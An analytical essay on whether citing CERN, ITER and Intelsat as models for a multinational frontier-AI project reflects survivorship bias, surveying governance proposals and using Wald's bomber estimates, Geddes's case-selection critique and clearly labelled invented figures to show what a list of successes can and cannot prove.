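# Survivorship bias in citing CERN, ITER and Intelsat as models for governing frontier AI

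## The three consortia and the objection to citing them

Proposals for the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often include a joint project, in which several countries would pool money, researchers and computing hardware to build advanced AI. Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some look further ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways governments could direct computing power, though its co-authors disagree about which items on the list are desirable. The label "CERN for AI" covers several different proposals for a publicly backed, multinational AI laboratory.

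Any such project would need a consortium, a body through which several states jointly fund, own or run a technical undertaking. Writers who think states could manage this often cite three precedents: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France; and Intelsat, which built a global system of communications satellites. Critics reply that none of the three handled a technology that could decide a war, as advanced AI might. They often call relying on these precedents survivorship bias. Strictly, that term means the error of studying only the cases that succeeded or lasted, because the failures have dropped out of view. How much weight a government should give the three precedents when it considers a joint AI project depends partly on whether citing them involves that error or a different one.

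### CERN, ITER and Intelsat

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is the oldest of the three. According to CERN, delegates of nine countries signed its convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, and three more countries said they would sign shortly. The twelve founders, listed in CERN's *Our Member States*, included the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Greece and Yugoslavia. The convention entered into force on 29 September 1954. Membership has since grown to 25 states, although Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain was not a member between 1969 and 1983. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the members collaborate in "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and do no work for military requirements. "Nuclear" here refers to the study of high-energy particles with accelerators, not to reactors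 or bombs. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 in data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. CERN switched the collider off on 29 June 2026 for a long upgrade and plans to start the rebuilt version in 2030.

ITER has fewer members, but they include most of the world's large powers. Ministers from China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its founding agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006 (ITER, 2006). The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) entered into force on 24 October 2007, after years of design work under the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the reactor's purpose is to "demonstrate the feasibility of fusion power"; it will not generate electricity. Europe delivered the last section of the reactor's steel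 vacuum vessel in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Engineers at the site in Cadarache lowered the seventh of nine core modules into place in late November, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026). Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) puts the project's delay at eight years: in July 2024 ITER's director-general moved the first production of plasma, once due in 2025, to 2033 at the earliest. Chip.pl gives 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen the reactor is meant to fuse.

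Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a commercial venture whose members invested capital, paid for the service they used and received a return. The United States committed itself to a global satellite system in 1962, when Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build one with other nations. In 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Definitive agreements, which reduced American control, took effect in 1973. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took its ordinary telephone traffic in the 1990s. Its members privatized it in 2001. The fullest case for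 Intelsat as a precedent is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Writers often cite these consortia as a more hopeful precedent than the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all nuclear activities that could lead to weapons. The Soviet Union refused the terms, and the plan failed.

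### The objection step by step

Critics usually put the objection in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it contains. Written out in full, it runs:

1. CERN, ITER and Intelsat succeeded.
2. The technologies that their members shared were not militarily decisive.
3. States find a technology harder to share if it is militarily decisive.
4. Frontier AI is, or may become, militarily decisive.
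5. Therefore the success of CERN, ITER and Intelsat is only weak evidence that states could share frontier AI.

The conclusion does not rule out that states could share frontier AI, or that other evidence might show that they could. It also leaves open whether a future AI consortium could copy some of the three bodies' rules, which is a question of design, not feasibility.

Critics grant for the sake of argument that the three bodies succeeded, but a consortium can succeed in getting founded, in lasting, or in delivering what its members paid for. CERN has done all three. ITER's members reached an agreement and are still building twenty years later, a considerable achievement for a group that includes the United States, Russia and China, but the reactor has never run. Intelsat delivered quickly. According to Forethought, it then held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications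 for over a decade, and its later decline had much to do with cheaper alternatives and the end of the Cold War, which had given the United States its original motive. That decline could be seen as a failure to last or as a sign that Intelsat had completed its job. The verdict on Intelsat depends partly on the period considered, and Forethought's favourable one rests mainly on the early years.

None of this helps the people who cite the consortia, however, because if ITER has not yet succeeded, it is a weaker precedent than they supposed. The objection needs both of its claims about military value, that decisive weapons are nearly impossible to share and that AI will be decisive in war. Most differences between a precedent and a new case are harmless; nobody thinks, for example, that CERN is a poor guide to AI because it is in Switzerland. A difference in military value matters only if military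 value changes how willing states are to share. Someone who thinks it doesn't can accept everything the critics believe about AI and still treat Intelsat as a good guide. Someone who thinks that AI will be economically important but not decisive in war can agree that decisive weapons are nearly impossible to share and still cite Intelsat.

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "decisive". A militarily decisive technology is one that governments believe could let its holder defeat or coerce a rival that lacks it. The definition refers to belief because governments decide whether to share a technology based on what they expect it to do. Those expectations could wreck a negotiation even if the technology later proved militarily disappointing. Usefulness to armed forces is a much lower standard. Armies buy trucks and weather forecasts, but no government thinks it could coerce a rival by keeping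 either to itself.

Communications satellites in the 1960s were militarily useful in this lower sense. In Forethought's account, American officials valued them because they could reach forces in remote areas and might keep working after a nuclear strike. The Department of Defense wanted to send everything except classified messages over the civilian network, and armed forces built their own systems for secret traffic. The Department also preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator, partly because they would work with simple and perhaps portable ground stations. Intelsat was therefore of real military interest, but better telephone links would not have let the United States defeat the Soviet Union. The launchers came closer to giving that kind of advantage, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead.

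Forethought describes satellites as "strategically important" and argues that the United States chose a multilateral project for this reason. That seems historically right, and it counts against a cruder version of the objection, which holds that states share only what they consider trivial. Yet the strategic value was mostly prestige and influence in developing countries. The United States could gain more of both by inviting others in, since a system it imposed alone would have made poor propaganda. Sharing is different when the advantage lies in having something a rival lacks, because giving the rival access removes the advantage. Intelsat therefore shows that states can share a technology when the political stakes are high, but it is less clear that it shows anything about cases where the stakes are coercive power.

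The two sides partly agree on the remaining steps. Forethought accepts that AGI will probably have more important military applications than satellites did, such as intelligence analysis, cyber operations, drone control and weapons research. It also accepts that the United States might be less willing to share technology with such uses, and that the law could make sharing difficult even for governments that wanted to. But it denies that these problems make the model unworkable. Forethought thinks a joint project still looks feasible if membership is limited, for example to the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), or if only a few founding members receive full access to the technology. The two sides therefore disagree about how large the military obstacle is and which states would have to join for the project to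 count as a success. A precedent could support a consortium of close allies but offer almost no support for one that includes both the United States and China, which would be much harder to build.

"Is, or may become" also covers two different situations. If governments already regard frontier AI as decisive, they have a reason to withhold it now. If they think only that it may become decisive, they might agree on terms before anyone knows who will be ahead, or they might start guarding it early to be safe. The objection applies in both situations, but its strength depends on which one is true.

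### Three complaints under one name

"Survivorship bias" is an odd name for the argument above, because none of its premises is about a consortium that collapsed and was forgotten. People who use the phrase about CERN, ITER and Intelsat may mean any of three complaints, and evidence that would settle one may not affect the others.

One complaint is that failed consortia have been forgotten, which is survivorship bias in the strict sense. If, for illustration, governments had tried to set up thirty consortia since 1945 and three had worked, a reader who knew only those three would think every attempt had succeeded, when only one in ten had. Testing this complaint requires a list of attempts that includes projects that members abandoned and those that never got past negotiations. The latter are hard to find because they never produced a laboratory. The Baruch Plan is a poor example of a forgotten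 failure, because people who write about AI governance remember it well.

The complaint in the numbered argument is different. It is that the cases involve the wrong kind of technology, so the sample is unrepresentative. Even if no failures have been left out, the cases may differ from frontier AI in a feature that affects the outcome. A complete list of attempts would not answer this complaint by itself. Adding every failed telescope and bankrupt satellite venture of the last eighty years would remove the survivorship bias, but the list would still contain nothing that resembles a decisive weapon. The relevant evidence is how states behaved when they tried to share technologies of real military importance, and whether AI is one of those technologies.

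This is a dispute about the reference class, the past cases used to judge how likely an outcome is in a new one. Forethought chooses its class by commercial use, while the critics choose theirs by military value. Forethought expects AGI to serve mainly commercial purposes, so it adds Intelsat to the models that other writers often suggest: CERN, which does scientific research, and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It does not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model. Both descriptions of AI could be correct, since a general-purpose technology can be a huge market and a source of military power at once. If so, the choice of class has to depend on which feature has more effect on whether states cooperate, rather than on whether AI is mainly commercial or military.

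The last complaint is that writers pick CERN, ITER and Intelsat because their stories are encouraging. To support it, one would have to look at how a writer searched for cases, which ones they considered and dropped, and whether they would have left out a case that had turned out less well. The evidence from Forethought's report is mixed. The report gives a reason for choosing Intelsat that is unrelated to the outcome, its commercial character, and discusses at length how satellites differ from AGI, including in military importance. But the first reason it gives for finding Intelsat promising is that Intelsat achieved what its founders intended, so success was at least part of the attraction.

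Even if the precedents were shown to have been chosen wishfully, they would not be worthless, because a writer looking for good news can still find a sound example. An existence proof, which cites a single case to show that something is possible, needs only one success, and ignoring the failures doesn't weaken it. Forethought presents Intelsat in this way, as a "proof of concept" for joint projects in commercially and strategically important technology. A critic can't rebut that claim by pointing out that Intelsat was chosen because it succeeded, and has to argue instead that what its members shared was too unlike frontier AI for Intelsat's success to carry over.

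## Who cites these consortia, who objects, and what reasons they give

Most writers who cite CERN, ITER and Intelsat as models for AI governance have given their reasons in print. They usually cite the consortia's size, the way members share costs, or some feature of their organisation, and in Europe they often mention the hope of catching up with the United States and China. Peace is a minor theme in these reasons, although a more specific version of the complaint about wishful selection is that writers like these three because all were peaceful, so their members never had to decide who would hold a weapon.

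### One label, several projects

Most of the discussion concerns CERN. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, took up the phrase a year later. In *CERN for AI*, the network says it wants publicly owned computing infrastructure and research that stops short of commercial products. CERN's scale was a large part of the appeal. A scientist quoted in Machinocene's *CERN for AI* looks "with envy" at its thousands of researchers and billions of dollars.

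The phrase now covers projects that have little in common. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. A comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts them into four kinds:

- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial AI companies
- an international institute that tests models for safety
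- a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power
- a joint project to build frontier models

The commenter drafted this summary with the chatbot Claude, so it may not follow the catalogue's wording. But GCSP describes the same confusion. Its open questions include whether the money should go to frontier models, socially useful applications or basic research, and whether members would build a central facility, a network or just a shared fund.

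Because of these differences, the military objection doesn't apply equally to all four. Science|Business reported, for example, that the European Commission's scientific advisers used the CERN label for a distributed institute that would give academics more computing power and data. Critics called the plan too narrow, too spread out and vague about its budget. Whether universities should share computing power doesn't depend on whether AI could win a war, so someone who thinks frontier AI is the next atomic bomb could still cite CERN in favour of such an institute.

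At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a "CERN for AI" that would centralise the training of frontier models in one facility. A separate agency would monitor computing hardware, and only countries that accepted its rules could import large numbers of advanced chips. The objection applies fully to this proposal, because governments would have to rely on a shared facility for a technology they might otherwise keep to themselves. The LessWrong commenter says that almost nobody openly argues for a version in which companies pause their own work and join a common project. The institute's proposal comes fairly close, though, and at least one other goes further.

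### What the precedents are meant to show

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), proposes a narrower project that would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to work on AI safety. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote that paper while at OpenAI, later set out his own plan in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, under which many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian effort.

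The main European proposal to copy CERN comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which makes its economic case in *EU needs a CERN moment*. Two AI professors, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, argue for a more faithful copy of CERN in *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business. Forethought's report differs from these because its precedent, Intelsat, was a business.

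Supporters of a joint project may cite a precedent as evidence that the project is feasible, or as an example of how to share costs. They may also cite it to suggest that international control would make the project more legitimate, or use it as a source of rules and structures to copy.

| Proposal | Precedent | Used mainly for | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | CERN, ITER | Design | Safety research would gain from greater scale, resources and coordination |
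| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | CERN, ITER | Design | Whoever concentrates the equipment in one place controls the technology |
| Brundage, 2024 | CERN | Cost-sharing, legitimacy | Pooled development could be safe, secure and in the global interest |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | CERN | Cost-sharing, feasibility | No single European country or company can afford the best chips |
| Forethought, 2025 | Intelsat | Feasibility, design | AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses |
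| Hoos and Irgens, 2026 | CERN | Cost-sharing, design | Europe needs technological sovereignty |

The objection applies to the feasibility claims, which only two of the six rely on heavily. Ho and colleagues argue that AI safety is a public good, that public goods tend to be underfunded, and that a prestigious project with exceptional computing power could draw in researchers who would otherwise work on something else. They don't argue that CERN proves governments would agree to anything, and they say the project need not be intergovernmental. They also cite CERN's approach to intellectual property as a guide to how members could own or license commercially valuable inventions.

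Ho and colleagues use different precedents for their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or acquire cutting-edge systems and distribute them. These include the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan. The Authority was never created, so it is not evidence of feasibility, but it was meant to hold a dangerous technology. The paper therefore uses peaceful precedents for research and a nuclear one for the custody of powerful systems, which is roughly what a careful critic would want.

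Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER in a footnote as projects that keep control of a technology by concentrating it physically. They point to CERN's Large Hadron Collider and say that no single nation could easily copy ITER. But both projects are hard to copy mainly because they are so expensive. No treaty forbids a country from building a rival collider, and CERN has never had to stop anyone from doing so. CERN is therefore no precedent for the enforcement that MAGIC, their proposed AI consortium, would need. Several companies already train frontier models by themselves, so MAGIC would require a worldwide ban on training runs above a certain size, enforced by cloud-computing providers.

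The paper's conclusion does look like a list of successes. It includes the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, an intellectual property agreement that has helped poorer countries obtain medicines, and the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. It does not mention a failed attempt to restrict a dangerous technology. But the examples were not chosen for being peaceful, since they include the Manhattan Project, and the authors say they are not addressing whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

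Brundage thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan, although he isn't sure that such a project is the right way to govern frontier AI. A critic who accepts the military objection would answer that if governments refuse to share because they expect AI to decide wars, a better plan might reduce their fears of being cheated but wouldn't by itself make them want to share.

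### The European version

The Centre for Future Generations is the think tank that relies most openly on CERN's success. *CERN for AI*, by Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, presents the original laboratory as historical proof that such joint projects work, and gives economic growth, security and trustworthy AI as reasons for wanting one. The full report, published under the Centre's earlier name, International Center for Future Generations, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of the budget for Horizon Europe, the European Union's seven-year research programme. The Centre argues that the Union's existing computing initiatives have been too small to compete.

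According to ICFG, the report came out on 4 September 2024, about seven weeks after the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, published guidelines for her new term that also called for a CERN for AI. The think tank had used CERN as proof of feasibility but did not treat it as a complete template. Its later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Centre for Future Generations), takes its basic structure from the ARPA model, which originated in an American defence agency that funds high-risk research. The blueprint also proposes tiers of membership so that sensitive technology is not shared with every member.

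In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a public-private partnership with €20 billion of EU funding for "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres). Hogan (2025), in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, found that experts welcomed the plan, though some doubted it would be enough to give Europe the lead. Hoos and Irgens think the Commission has used CERN's name for initiatives that fall far short of it. Their campaign for a single research centre continued into 2026. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from an association of technical universities, warns against diluting or repackaging the idea.

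Hoos and Irgens also give an unusually hard-headed account of CERN's origins. They say the twelve founders wanted to understand nuclear physics and atomic technology because Europe could not recover or be independent otherwise, and pooled their resources because none of them could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone. Hoos and Irgens mention the horrors of nationalism, but as a reason for writing a binding treaty. Whether or not this history is accurate, it suggests that CERN's distance from power politics is not what attracts them to it.

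Some proposals that reach beyond Europe have similar motives. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud’homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could build frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty.

Some do cite CERN as a peaceful ideal. Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, describes it as the post-war ideal of science beyond borders "in the service of discovery and peace". But the preceding sentence is about work on a scale that no country could have managed alone, and the institution it discusses would coordinate safety research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also spoken of CERN in idealistic terms. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis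 on the future of AI* (2026), he said "I think so" and recalled a long-held dream that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near. These two come closest to fitting the charge, but neither represents the proposals as a whole.

### Failed and difficult cases in the same field

AI governance researchers don't study only encouraging precedents, since they have written a great deal about nuclear weapons. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She kept 43 that engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations. They cover early attempts to control nuclear technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

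Many of these works study efforts that went badly. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States succeeded and failed in sharing nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. He concluded that the more complex technologies required close cooperation and much trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. The Baruch Plan comes up repeatedly. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame its failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance, and infer that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

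The MAGIC paper, by Hausenloy and colleagues, cites the Manhattan Project to show that governments can keep a huge programme secret. Toby Ord's study of the same project undermines that precedent by documenting how Soviet spies penetrated it. Ord expects that key ideas from an AI project would leak at a similar rate, even with comparable security.

Some of the writers who suggest joint projects must have known about the difficult cases, because they have also studied failures or warned about the limits of the nuclear comparison. Dafoe co-wrote both the study of the Baruch Plan and the paper by Ho and colleagues. Sastry and colleagues included a joint megaproject among their options for governing computing power. Hatz reports in her review that they mainly adapt the logic of controlling nuclear material, and that they warn about where the comparison fails. For example, chips are harder to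 detect than uranium, and the leak of a finished AI model has no direct nuclear parallel.

Still, the review can't show what share of the field these 43 works make up, because Hatz looked only for works that draw on nuclear history. She also defined the nuclear domain broadly and included "CERN" among her search terms. Nuclear history is also not all failure. Several of the works take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model, though most analyses of it stress its limits.

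AI governance writers do not ignore hard cases. The evidence suggests that they tend to use nuclear history when discussing control, secrecy or inspection, and CERN when discussing joint projects. Ho and colleagues' use of the Atomic Development Authority is one exception. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* is another. It proposes a venture with an initial endowment of at least $15 billion and names ITER, CERN and the Baruch Plan together as models. Someone would have to collect the joint-project proposals and count the precedents in each to find out how general the pattern is.

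Even that count wouldn't show why anyone chose CERN. People write proposals to persuade, so they publish the reasons they expect readers to accept. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* calls the pitch "seductive", because an invitation to build something together is more appealing than a demand to ban it. That appeal could explain why the name is popular even if nobody believed CERN was good evidence.

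Motive may also matter less than it seems, because the sample could be unrepresentative even if every stated reason is sincere. Suppose a writer wants an example of large-scale open research and gives no thought to war. Secret weapons programmes will rarely qualify, because secrecy limits who can join and what they can publish, so the writer will end up with peaceful examples without having looked for them.

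### The objectors

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the longest recent critique of the analogy, argues that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, which a new laboratory would not solve. It expects the politically realistic version to produce a public lab two or three generations behind the leading companies. It says a version in which those companies paused and merged their projects could help, but that their chief executives are unlikely to accept it. It recommends first agreeing a treaty that sets limits on dangerous AI, then creating an inspection body like the IAEA.

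The post then supports this sequence with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and the EU's AI Act, which are also encouraging precedents. Ho and colleagues give a less encouraging one, the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties tried and failed to agree on verification. Evidently, people who don't favor CERN as a model also pick agreements that worked, and a critic who objects to this practice should object to it in both cases.

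Darryl Wright came closer to the charge of survivorship bias in a project for an AI governance course that began in October 2023. Wright accepted that the comparison with CERN conveys the idea of a large new collaboration, but warned that it could give people a false sense that they know how to set one up. This objection concerns unearned confidence drawn from a familiar success, so it applies whether or not AI has military uses.

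The best evidence for the military part of the objection comes from officials and the proposers themselves. A Commission source told Science|Business that AI's sensitivity would make it hard for countries to agree on one central site. The EU already excludes non-members from some projects in fields it considers strategic, such as cybersecurity, and a Swiss researcher told Swissinfo that his country could lose access to European AI projects for similar reasons. Switzerland is one of CERN's two host countries and has no military rivals. If AI's sensitivity can limit even Switzerland's participation, it would presumably limit cooperation between the United States and China far more.

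Ho and colleagues concede that their Frontier AI Collaborative might have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, because the systems most useful for defence could also be the most dangerous to spread. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a direct trade-off between inclusion and security, so they would let many countries join the moratorium but only a select group work on the most advanced research. Forethought would also limit membership or access. All three set these limits because they accept that military value makes sharing harder.

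Boudreaux and colleagues offer the most developed account of the underlying difficulty, although they write about arms control rather than joint laboratories. In Hatz's summary, they argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like. They go further than the usual objection by specifying conditions under which rivals did cooperate over a decisive technology.

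The parts of the survivorship argument are spread across different works. Ho and colleagues, Hausenloy and colleagues, Forethought and Hatz all discuss precedents at length, but none of them combines these parts into a sustained argument that choosing CERN, ITER and Intelsat biases the conclusion. The closest Hatz's review comes is a methodological warning from Zaidi and Dafoe that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that the historical record may itself be biased. Their warning also applies to critics, because a single case, whether the failed attempt to share the atomic bomb or CERN's success, can't show how often similar efforts succeed or fail.

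## What a list of successes can and cannot show

A list of successful consortia can mislead in two ways, which are easier to tell apart with invented numbers. Suppose governments have proposed 50 joint technical projects since 1945. Forty concern civilian technologies, and 24 of those succeed. Ten concern militarily decisive technologies, and one of those succeeds.

| Technology (invented figures) | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
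|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Decisive | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| All | 25 | 25 | 50% |

A writer looks for precedents among projects that worked and finds 25, of which 24 are civilian. The writer then proposes a joint project to build frontier AI, which we assume for this example belongs in the decisive row, and cites the excellent record of such projects.

Part of the mistake comes from leaving out the failures. Without them, civilian projects seem to succeed 100% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. This is survivorship bias in the strict sense, and a historian could correct it by finding the 16 civilian projects that collapsed or never got past negotiation.

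Counting the failed civilian projects would correct only part of the mistake. With all 40 civilian projects included, the writer would still give the AI project a 60% chance of success, when the right figure is 10%. More research into civilian projects would not reduce this error, because they are the wrong reference class. Pooling all 50 projects would lower the estimate only to 50%, because the civilian projects outnumber the others four to one.

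A writer who makes both mistakes estimates a success rate of 100% when the true rate is 10%. The missing failures account for 40 of those 90 percentage points, and using civilian projects to judge decisive ones accounts for the other 50, but that split depends entirely on the invented figures. The choice of class would cause almost all of the error if civilian projects nearly always succeeded, and none of it if decisive projects succeeded just as often as civilian ones. The example assumes that the rates differ, and explaining why they might requires a theory of how states bargain.

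### Working back from the survivors

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is a story about bombers in the Second World War, though Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for its best parts. In the story, the American air force plans to armour the fuselage because returning planes have many holes there and few around the engines. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, tells the officers to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there don't come back. Wald's surviving memoranda are highly technical and contain no recommendations to the military, although a colleague later recalled that officers had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

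The memoranda are more useful here than the legend, because they show how to estimate what happened to the missing planes. In a hypothetical example, Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, supposed that 400 planes went out and 359 returned. From the losses and the number of hits on each returning plane, he calculated that a plane had an 85% chance of surviving a single hit. The engines made up 26.9% of the plane's area but had only 19.3% of the hits on the survivors. Wald multiplied the overall chance by the ratio of these shares:

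0.85 × (19.3 / 26.9) = 0.61

A plane hit in the engine had a 61% chance of surviving that hit, compared with 95% for a plane hit in the fuselage, which took more than its share of the hits.

The same formula works for the invented projects. Decisive technologies make up 20% of the proposals but 4% of the successes, and half of all proposals succeed. The success rate for decisive technologies is therefore 0.50 × (4 / 20), or 10%. Someone who knew the overall success rate and the mix of proposals could work this out from the list of successes without studying any failures.

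Wald could do this because he had a good idea of where the bullets had hit. He assumed that they hit each part of a plane in proportion to its area, and that a plane that had survived one hit was no more likely to be brought down by the next. Nobody has a comparable basis for estimating how many joint projects of each kind were proposed. If a list of successful consortia includes hardly any that worked on decisive technologies, that may be because such projects fail or because governments rarely propose them, and the list alone can't show which.

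### Which cases could settle the disagreement

The critics and the people who cite CERN can agree on how often civilian projects succeed and disagree only about decisive ones. Hypothesis A, the critics' view, is that projects succeed 60% of the time if the technology is civilian and 10% of the time if it is decisive. Hypothesis B is that they succeed 60% of the time in both cases. An observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, measures how strongly.

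| Observation | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian project succeeds | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 (favours neither) |
| Civilian project fails | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 (favours neither) |
| Decisive project fails | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 in favour of A |
| Decisive project succeeds | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 in favour of B |

If CERN is a civilian success, it belongs in the first row. Someone who thought A and B equally likely before hearing about CERN should still think so afterwards, and adding ITER and Intelsat makes no difference. One failure to share a decisive technology would raise the probability of A from 50% to 69%. One success would raise the probability of B from 50% to 86%, or odds of about 6 to 1. That would outweigh two failures, which together favor A by about 5.1 to 1 (2.25 × 2.25). A single real case of states sharing a decisive technology would therefore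 be a more encouraging precedent than any number of civilian projects like CERN.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that, once we know which hypothesis is true, knowing one project's outcome doesn't help us predict another's. On that assumption, the nine failures and one success in the example favour A by about 246 to 1. Real projects are rarely this independent. If all nine failed because of the same quarrel between the same two superpowers, they should count as closer to one failure than nine, and 246 to 1 greatly overstates the evidence for A.

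The comparison of A with B leaves out a third hypothesis, C, that joint projects succeed only 10% of the time whatever the technology. Some people may hold this view because they doubt that states can run anything complicated together. CERN is strong evidence against C, because a civilian success is six times as probable under A or B. Someone who gave the three hypotheses equal weight would put a decisive project's chance of success at 27% before seeing any civilian success and 33% after seeing one.

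CERN can therefore make a shared AI project look somewhat more feasible to a person who was pessimistic about cooperation in general. But the effect is limited, because further civilian successes can at most rule out C, which would leave A and B equally likely and the estimate at 35%. Most critics of the CERN analogy already accept that civilian consortia can work, so they have no reason to change their estimate.

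### Choosing cases by their outcome

Social scientists make the same mistake when they try to explain success by studying only successes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from research on economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast tended to study Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped an economy grow.

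Geddes scored labor repression in a much larger set of developing countries, from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slight trend was the opposite of what the theory predicted. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often, but scholars had not studied them. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, because her test left out other influences on growth.

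She also found that scholars could make this mistake without deliberately choosing successful cases. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation. A specialist might study East Asia for reasons unrelated to growth, but the region had grown unusually fast, so choosing countries there was almost the same as choosing them for their growth. Writers who look for examples of large, open research projects may make a similar mistake. If open projects succeed more often than secret ones, a search for open projects will turn up successes even if no one is looking for them.

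The date a study ends can have the same effect. Geddes reexamined an essay on Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman, who had argued that countries eventually learn to control inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. Figures up to 1972 showed no lasting improvement. Whether Intelsat looks like a success also depends on the end date.

Geddes's warning against selecting cases by outcome also appears in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a textbook by Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba. Collier and Mahoney discuss both works in *Insights and Pitfalls*, and argue that researchers should worry about selection bias even if they have no interest in generalising from their cases. They add that misunderstandings about the outcome under study sometimes hamper debates about selection bias. Debates about the three consortia could easily have this problem,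 since "success" may mean getting founded, lasting or delivering.

Governments choose which treaties to sign before any scholar chooses which to study. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) asked why states so rarely break their treaties. Other scholars had inferred from this record that treaties hardly need enforcement. Downs and colleagues compared this inference to that of a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears about as few wrong notes at its concerts as at those of a rival district that kept its support for music, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little of them.

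To judge how demanding a treaty is, they proposed measuring its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, larger agreed cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits. A cut of 5% holds if each side can punish cheating by raising its own tariffs for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

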